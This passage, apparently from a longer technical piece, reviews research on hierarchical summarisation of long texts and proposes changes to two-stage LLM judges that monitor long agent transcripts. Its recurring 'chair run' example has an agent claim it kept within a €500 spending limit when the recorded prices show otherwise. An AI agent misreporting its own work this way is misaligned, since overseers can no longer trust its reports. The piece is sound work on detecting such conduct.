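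For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15% received a 5, but the model's average rating was well below that of human summaries. Whole-book summaries also received lower ratings than the summaries from any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulate from level to level.

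One error came from a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* where a man asks the main character for her hand. The wider chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the short passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues also expected trouble with themes that build up through small details, each too minor to appear in a chapter summary.

The researchers added a question about the book to the prompt at every step to focus the summaries on relevant information. In a sample of 100 questions, the final summaries contained the correct answer to 29, compared with 10 without the question. The researchers marked the answers themselves, and they had to rerun the whole procedure for every question.

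### How merging spreads invented content

A mistake like the marriage proposal can lead to others as summaries are merged. The next call has no evidence that the proposal is false, and might add that the character is engaged. A later call might connect the engagement with somebody else's wedding, leaving the summary with three false statements that support each other.

Each merge can also lose or invent something, and *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) argues for fewer rewrites of the same text for this reason. Suppose each rewrite has an independent 3% chance of spoiling a particular fact. The chance that the fact survives three levels of merging is 0.97³, or about 91%. The chance that it survives 40 updates to a running summary is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%.

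Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried to limit the damage by returning passages of the source to the model at each merge. They compared three ways of choosing the passages:

- Extraction: a separate model, trained for this purpose, picks the most important sentences from each chunk.
- Retrieval: a search program uses the chunk's summary as a query and returns the passages whose wording matches it best.
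- Citation: the summarising model cites a numbered passage after every sentence, and the program keeps the passages with the most citations.

The passages either replaced the summaries or supported them. In the supporting version, the prompt instructed the model to take the gist from the summaries and use the passages "for proofreading only". At higher levels, the program selected only from the passages it had kept at the level below, so it could not recover any it had dropped earlier.

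### What the source passages improved

Ou and Lapata tested these methods on 151 court cases and 194 novels, averaging about 156,000 and 133,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 read them in chunks of 8,000 tokens. One measure, AlignScore, checks whether the source supports the summary. Another, PRISMA, breaks the summary and an expert's reference summary into single facts and measures how well the two sets match. These are the results for the 70B model:

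| Method | Court cases, AlignScore | Court cases, PRISMA | Novels, AlignScore | Novels, PRISMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, text cut to fit | 77.6 | 41.5 | 57.9 | 35.2 |
| Merging summaries alone | 76.3 | 48.2 | 57.8 | 42.2 |
| Supported by extracted passages | 79.0 | 49.7 | 58.5 | 45.6 |
| Supported by retrieved passages | 78.8 | 49.8 | 59.3 | 44.3 |
| Supported by cited passages | 83.9 | 46.8 | 57.0 | 40.8 |
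| Replaced by extracted passages | 79.9 | 42.7 | 59.7 | 23.5 |
| Replaced by retrieved passages | 80.3 | 43.8 | 66.7 | 25.4 |
| Replaced by cited passages | 85.8 | 40.6 | 78.4 | 21.8 |

Replacing the summaries with passages made the output closer to the source but much worse at covering the story. The resulting summaries dwelt on casual dialogue and scene descriptions, since a passage uses many words on one event. With the 8B model, raising the limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens increased PRISMA on novels only from 23.3 to 27.9, while using summaries supported by retrieved passages gave 38.4.

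Adding extracted or retrieved passages to the summaries raised PRISMA scores by 1.5 to 3.4 points, but adding cited passages lowered them. Ou and Lapata found that the model had trouble citing accurately, which matters for any judge that relies on a model's own references.

On novels, the gain from adding source passages came mostly from better coverage, although the passages were meant to reduce invented details. With extracted passages, the summaries included 37.9% of the reference facts, up from 32.7%. The reference supported 57.2% of the facts in the summaries, down slightly from 59.4%. This drop doesn't prove that the summaries invented more, because a true detail counts against a summary if the expert left it out of the reference. But SummaC, which checks summaries against the source, also gave all three supporting methods slightly lower scores on novels than merging alone.

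Ou and Lapata's best evidence that extracted passages improve accuracy is a manual check of summaries of one novel. The source fully supported 72.7% of the claims in the version made with extracted passages and 59.1% of those in the version made by merging alone. These percentages could come from as few as 22 claims per summary, a difference of only three claims.

### Full text against compression in event summaries

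Ou and Lapata's single pass did worse than merging, but many of their texts exceeded the model's window and had to be cut. *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (Pratapa and Mitamura, 2025) made a fairer comparison by limiting every method to the same 128,000 tokens. Its three datasets have about 76 to 186 documents per summary. SummHay has synthetic news and conversations, Background has the history of news events, and WCEP has short news summaries from Wikipedia.

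The scores below, for Llama 3.1 8B, measure how much the facts in a summary overlap with those in a reference. For the last two columns, one of the researchers compared the four summaries of each of 62 SummHay examples without knowing which method had produced which, and could declare ties.

| Method | SummHay | Background | WCEP | Times best | Times worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 33.9 | 15.6 | 30.7 | 28 | 10 |
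| Retrieval of up to 32,000 tokens | 35.3 | 16.9 | 29.7 | 45 | 4 |
| Merging summaries | 16.0 | 13.1 | 26.2 | 13 | 44 |
| Running summary | 23.2 | 10.0 | 24.0 | 18 | 21 |

Most of the facts missing from the final summaries had been in earlier ones. Pratapa and Mitamura measured how many reference facts the summaries contained at each stage. The best intermediate summary had far more than the final one, and often more than the full-text summary. Merged summaries lost names and numbers as they became more abstract. The running summary often contained the right facts at some point, then lost them as the model read less important documents.

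The comparison of stages slightly favors the intermediate summaries, because the researchers used the reference to pick the best one. Length may also explain part of the gap on SummHay, where the merged summaries averaged 106 words and the full-text ones averaged 162. On the other two datasets, the lengths were nearly equal and merging still did worse.

A two-stage judge with one round of notes merges them once, so it should lose less detail than these systems. If it needs another layer to condense the notes, that layer is most likely to drop the names and numbers a judge needs, such as the two prices in the chair run.

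A newer comparison also favours the full text, but by a smaller margin. In *SPD-RAG*, Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026) gave each document to a separate agent, which searched it for items on a shared list. A final model then combined the findings. On 102 questions over 200,000 to 250,000 tokens, the system scored 58.1, against 68.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the full text. The system cost 37.9% as much. It used only about a fifth fewer tokens, so the saving came mainly from running the agents on a cheaper model.

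The gap was small when the task was to compare figures from several reports (42.2 and 42.7), since the list could name the figures to collect. It was much larger when each step of the reasoning depended on an earlier one (44.1 and 60.9). The notes always fitted into one call, so the experiment doesn't test repeated merging.

### Attaching the quoted lines

The summarisation results suggest four changes to a two-stage judge, all of which are proposals. The closest test on transcripts is in LongRCA Bench, whose method had the final call read the original text of suspicious steps as well as summaries, but it didn't isolate the effect of the original text. The costs below assume the earlier example of a 600,000-token transcript with 12 chunks and 500-token notes.

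The simplest change is to attach the relevant transcript lines to every finding. Anthropic's reports cite interactions so that people can check them, but here the lines would go to the final judge. The chunk judge should give only message numbers and let a program copy the text, because a model that copies the text itself may drop a minus sign. *sui-1* (Droste, Harries and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to create training data for a summariser. Every source sentence had a short code, summaries cited the codes, and the codes stayed in place when chunk summaries were merged. A program then checked that each cited code existed, and 95.2% passed.

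Quoted lines can reduce the aggregator loss because they help the final judge settle conflicts like the one over the payment module's tests. They can also reduce the model loss by exposing some of the chunk judges' misreadings. With 12 notes, five findings per note and 60 tokens of quoted text per finding, the final judge reads 12 × 5 × 60 = 3,600 extra tokens.

But a genuine quotation can still mislead. The line about the character's hand would seem to confirm the marriage proposal, because the dance is mentioned elsewhere in the chapter and not in the quoted line. Quotations also can't help with an event that the chunk judge left out.

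### Giving every chunk judge the task and the rules

The program can include the user's messages and any standing instructions, with their message numbers, in every chunk judge's prompt. The numbers matter because a rule given in chunk 7 doesn't apply to an action in chunk 3. Copying the instructions in full is safer than summarising them, unless they are very long.

Giving every chunk judge the user's instructions makes the notes less likely to omit facts that matter only because of an instruction in another chunk. If the user protected a folder in chunk 2, the judge of chunk 9 can flag its deletion. Correct answers tripled when Wu and colleagues added the question to every step, which is encouraging, though they used novels and a very old model. If the instructions take up 1,000 tokens, the twelve chunk judges read 12,000 more tokens in total, or 2% of the transcript.

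Knowing the rules doesn't help when no single chunk breaks one, as in the chair run.

### Recording commitments and changes of state

Besides faults, chunk judges should therefore record every promise and permission, every purchase with its price, every file the agent created, moved or deleted, and every check with its result. They should also state when a category is empty. In the chair run, the final judge would then see both prices.

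A general request to include anything important is unlikely to be enough. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges given the transcript of a medical consultation notice facts missing from the doctor's notes. Each flawed set of notes had a matching version without the flaw. Eight judge designs scored the flawed version lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, where 50% is chance.

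Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the notes for each one. A version that used a series of calls detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt with the same procedure detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Fox and colleagues still found no method that caught most omissions, so a second model that checks chunk notes this way would miss many omissions too. It would also have to read all 600,000 tokens again.

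A list of categories mainly reduces the task loss, because it gives the chunk judge a place to record facts that look harmless. It serves the same purpose as the planner's rewritten instructions, but a designer can write it once for many transcripts. If it adds 300 tokens to each of 12 notes, the final judge reads 3,600 more tokens. For the run with 260 chunks, the notes would grow from 130,000 to 208,000 tokens. The program should join the lists unchanged rather than have a model condense them, since a model tends to remove names and numbers when it merges text.

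The list can't cover everything. If it leaves out the style of the chairs, the notes may not show the drift from stacking chairs to leather ones. Akay and colleagues suspect that their system had a similar problem because its shared list was too vague for technical papers.

### Letting the final judge reread passages

The last change is to let the final judge open the passages that the notes cite. This makes it a judge with tools, though a limited one. The definition in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) requires only a single targeted check that feeds into the verdict.

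Rereading the source passages can correct misreadings, so it reduces the harm from the chunk judges' mistakes as well as the aggregator loss. It can also recover details that a note left out, if the note cites the right passage. Suppose the note on chunk 2 reads "ordered three chairs (M160)", with no price. A final judge checking the agent's claim about the €500 limit can open M160 and find the €270 price.

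To catch faults that the chunk judges missed, the final judge has to check the passages behind reassuring notes as well as those behind accusations. If it opens only the passages behind accusations, it will correct only false accusations. In the chair run, no chunk judge made an accusation, so the final judge would have opened no passages.

Models seem fairly good at checking a claim once they have the right passage. In *EG-GRPO* (2026), a judge assessed whether retrieved text supported 67 claims from ten runs of a search agent. It agreed with human annotators on 91.0% of the claims, or all but about six. The sample was small, and the evidence was probably easier to interpret than an agent's intentions.

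Showing the source to the model that combines the reports may also have a drawback. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, had several models look for errors in long mathematical solutions. In one version, a final judge read the solution and the models' findings. In the other, a moderator led a debate among the models without seeing the solution. They worried that a moderator who saw it would form an opinion and stop calling on the models that disagreed. They did not isolate the effect of withholding the solution, so their concern is a reason for caution about sharing the source rather than a finding.

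The worry matters less for a two-stage judge, because its final call is supposed to form an opinion. A more serious risk is that the final judge reads a short excerpt and overrules a chunk judge that had read everything around it. Each passage should therefore include several messages before and after the cited one. Ten 2,000-token passages would add 20,000 tokens. With the quoted lines and the longer notes, the final judge would read about 33,000 tokens instead of 6,000, which is still less than one chunk.

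### Facts that no note points to

None of these changes guarantees that the final judge learns of an event that a chunk judge left out completely. Let $a$ be the notes and $R(a, x)$ the passages of transcript $x$ that they lead the judge to open. The verdict is then

$$h(a, R(a, x)).$$

Two transcripts that produce the same notes and the same opened passages still get the same verdict, even if they differ elsewhere. Retrieval based on a summary has the same weakness, because it searches for text similar to what the summary already contains.

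The judge could also read some chunks at random. If it reads two of the 12 chunks, which total 100,000 tokens, it has a 1 in 6 chance of reading any particular one. If the missing fact is spread over two chunks, as the chair prices are, the chance of reading both is 1 in 66.

A second round of questions is more promising. After reading about the spending limit, the final judge could ask every chunk judge to list the agent's purchases and prices. The chunk judges would have to read the transcript again, which takes another 600,000 tokens, though this would cost less if the provider discounts text the model has recently processed. It also works only if the final judge asks, and in the chair run it has little reason to, because the agent said it had kept to the limit. A program could instead ask about every rule the user set, whether or not the notes suggest a violation.
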